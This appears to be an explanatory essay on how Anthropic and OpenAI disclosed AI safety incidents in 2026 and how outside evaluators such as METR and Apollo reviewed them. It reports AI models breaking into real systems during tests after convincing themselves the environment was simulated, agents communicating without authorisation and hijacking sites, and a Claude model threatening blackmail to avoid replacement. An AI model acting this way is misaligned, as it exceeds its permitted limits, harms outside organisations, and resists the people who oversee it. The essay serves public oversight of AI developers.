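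Anthropic's partners could have caught it exaggerating the danger, because software makers can check whether a reported weakness exists. Later events also made the danger look real. On 4 August the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body with no models to sell, reported that Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the live internet during one of its tests. The model was running without its usual safeguards, so the episode supports Anthropic's decision to strengthen them before a general release, even if the company may also have enjoyed the publicity.

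### The letter to Congress

On 30 July 2026 Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had broken into the systems of three real organisations during cybersecurity tests. It had found the incidents by reviewing 141,006 test runs. Claude was told in the tests that it had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the machines connected. No outsider is known to have forced this disclosure, though Anthropic began its review only after OpenAI admitted to a similar failure.

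Representative Greg Casar and 21 other members of Congress sent Amodei 17 questions in a letter published by the Office of Rep. Casar (2026) on 10 August. They asked Anthropic to release its logs and questioned its claim that these were operational failures, not alignment failures. The claim seemed to rest on the models' written reasoning, which showed that they believed the internet was simulated. The members pointed out that, according to Anthropic's own research, such reasoning often omits what actually influences a model's behavior.

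Anthropic replied on 24 August. Calvin later quoted its statement to Congress that the incidents were "best understood as a consequence of the misconfiguration, rather than evidence of misaligned goals". A week after the reply, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) gave a different account. It attributed the incidents to a security failure and two alignment problems: motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. Anthropic said it had described both problems in earlier system cards, so it already knew its models had these tendencies when it wrote to Congress.

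Casar (2026) called the reply insufficient. He complained that Anthropic had withheld the logs and not fully answered most of the questions, including how often its models had acted outside their authorised limits in the past year. Anthropic did disclose in its reply that Mythos 5 had recognised that its action would be a real attack if its surroundings were real, and had then convinced itself they weren't. Casar used this admission against the company. He also wrote that nobody outside Anthropic could evaluate its assurance that the safeguards on its public models would have prevented the incidents.

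Anthropic's first count was also wrong. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), published on 9 September, reported a fourth incident, from January. The original search had missed a set of transcripts, and staff discovered the gap while collecting material for METR. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million that looked relevant, and found nothing else as serious.

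Anthropic deserves some credit for publicly correcting itself twice within ten days. But Casar had asked whether the three incidents were the only ones, and they were not. The episode also suggests that an outside review can improve disclosure before the reviewers have read anything, because the company has to organize its records for them.

### OpenAI's report on the Hugging Face breach

OpenAI had less choice about disclosing its agents' attack on Hugging Face, because the victim had already reported a break-in. It published a technical report on 26 August. METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety non-profit, also investigated and published their findings the same day. In its report, OpenAI admitted that one of its teams had noticed the models communicating without authorisation in late May, but nobody had escalated the matter.

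Casar's letter to Anthropic a week later is the best evidence that this disclosure earned OpenAI some respect. He asked Anthropic to commit to a report of "comparable depth", with a full timeline and all of METR's findings. He had a reason to praise OpenAI, since he was trying to put pressure on its rival, but he was also a critic of the industry and still used OpenAI's report as the standard for other companies.

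The credit may not have lasted long. In early September Reuters reported that OpenAI's agents had also hijacked a German-language wiki and other sites. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic reports fourth cybersecurity incident with early version of Claude*, OpenAI had chosen not to disclose the hijackings until Reuters reported them. Readers of the August report did not know there was anything to disclose, so they could not have treated OpenAI's silence about the wiki as a sign of bad news.

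### System cards and the price of candour

A company that publishes bad news about its own product should be easy to believe. Anthropic published such news in May 2025 in its 120-page system card for Claude Opus 4. In one test, Anthropic gave the model invented emails showing that an engineer planned to replace it and was having an affair, and the model frequently threatened to reveal the affair.

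Fortune's *When an AI model misbehaves, the public deserves to know* described a backlash on social media, where some people said the results made users distrust both the model and Anthropic. It raised the concern that other companies would disclose less to avoid the same treatment. Google had recently published the card for one of its models weeks late, and OpenAI had released GPT-4.1 without one, saying it wasn't a frontier model.

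Anthropic lost trust with some readers who believed the blackmail result, and also with some who thought it was a stunt. According to Transformer's *Are AI scheming evaluations broken?*, David Sacks said it was easy to steer a model towards a "headline-grabbing result". He had a point, because the researchers in Anthropic's study had deliberately closed off the model's other options until it chose blackmail, and most news coverage didn't emphasise this. Aengus Lynch, the study's lead author, defended the approach as a way to teach people what the risks look like.

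### What METR could say about the risk reports

Since February 2026, Anthropic's safety policy has required regular risk reports, in which the company argues for its own estimate of the danger. Zvi Mowshowitz noted in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the company promised only to "work towards" full outside review of these reports.

In March, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic gave METR five passages it had cut from the public version and answered more than two dozen questions. In May, METR reviewed the section of Anthropic's February risk report on AI that automates research. METR (2026) found that the report did not adequately support Anthropic's conclusion that the risk of catastrophe was very low. The conclusion could still be true, but an ordinary reader without access to the private material would have had trouble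 spotting the gap in the published evidence.

METR's review of the August report was more limited. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) called their review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, "relatively lightweight" and based it only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. According to a heading in thezvi's newsletter, METR questioned the method but agreed that the risk was low.

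Anthropic had the right to redact or veto the August review. It did neither, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions after hearing its comments. But the right to veto weakens even an unaltered favourable review, because readers can't know whether the company would have allowed a harsher one. The published review did question Anthropic's method, which shows that the company allowed some criticism. The reviewers published on 20 October, more than three months after the period the report covered, which is a long time when a company is developing new models this quickly.

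### The embedded evaluators

In September Amodei promised embedded evaluators the same access as Anthropic's employees, and Altman promised the same at OpenAI. In October Reuters reported that both companies had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish. METR then set out its own conditions, including private interviews with staff and openness about redactions. A day later Anthropic announced terms that met some of them, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. The arrangements varied a good deal by late November:

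| Evaluator | Access | Right to publish | Progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR, at Anthropic | Roughly that of Anthropic's own risk assessors, but not customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture | Needs no approval; may publicly dispute redactions | Six staff in place by 15 October |
| SecureBio, at Anthropic | The August risk report's chapter on chemical and biological weapons | Needs Anthropic's approval | Reviewing the chapter in October |
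| Faculty, part of Accenture, at Anthropic | More limited than METR's | More limited than METR's | At an early stage in October |
| Apollo Research, at OpenAI | Selected models, training data, test results and monitoring systems | Two reports; OpenAI may ask for redactions, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable | Agreement signed on 16 November for four months' work |

OpenAI also signed agreements with METR, Transluce and Goodfire. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz praised the choice of evaluators but said the terms fell short of what Altman had promised. OpenAI offered access to "some of the same internal resources" that its researchers use, which is less than employee-level access. It presented the agreements as fulfilling the White House accord and did not mention Altman's pledge.

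The right to point out redactions matters more than it may seem. METR and Redwood had tried out an embedded evaluation at OpenAI between 21 July and 11 August. According to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*, they gave the company a 61-page report, published only a broad summary, and could not independently disclose what OpenAI had redacted. Like Dye's listeners, readers of the summary couldn't tell whether the company was hiding anything.

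Apollo's terms are better because Apollo can tell readers when OpenAI refuses to confirm something an employee said, and explain how the refusal limits Apollo's conclusions. It still can't publish the statement itself unless OpenAI confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. But readers can ask why OpenAI refused, so OpenAI has more reason to confirm harmless statements.

Even with these rights, an evaluator often asks readers to trust its judgement of evidence they can't see. A reader who accepts the conclusions of METR's heavily redacted November report has to trust METR instead of Anthropic's account, so the evaluator's independence matters.

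METR relies on donations and takes no payment from the companies, though they give it access and free use of their models, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*. Losing that access would make its work much harder, so it isn't fully independent. Accenture has a more obvious conflict of interest. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic will pay Accenture directly for its evaluation and that the two companies have run a joint business group since December 2025. Accenture therefore doesn't meet the standard that a group of evaluators proposed in an open letter, which is that embedded evaluators should have no other significant commercial business with the developers they assess. Anthropic and OpenAI also choose their own evaluators, so they could avoid any they expected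 to be difficult.

Security specialists disagreed about how much METR could achieve. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, John Strand of Black Hills Information Security called the arrangement the best news he had seen all week. Jacob Krell of Suzu Labs thought that six people could not audit a frontier AI company and would spend most of their time keeping up with its documents. Both can be right, since six people may find serious problems and still miss others.

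Evaluators also depend on employees who are willing to talk. In October OpenAI dismissed three employees for what it called violations of its policies on sensitive information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believed they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). OpenAI disputed this. Balesni wrote that former colleagues were now afraid to speak and worried the company would search their personal phones for messages to evaluators. If he is right, Apollo may learn less from OpenAI's staff than its agreement allows.
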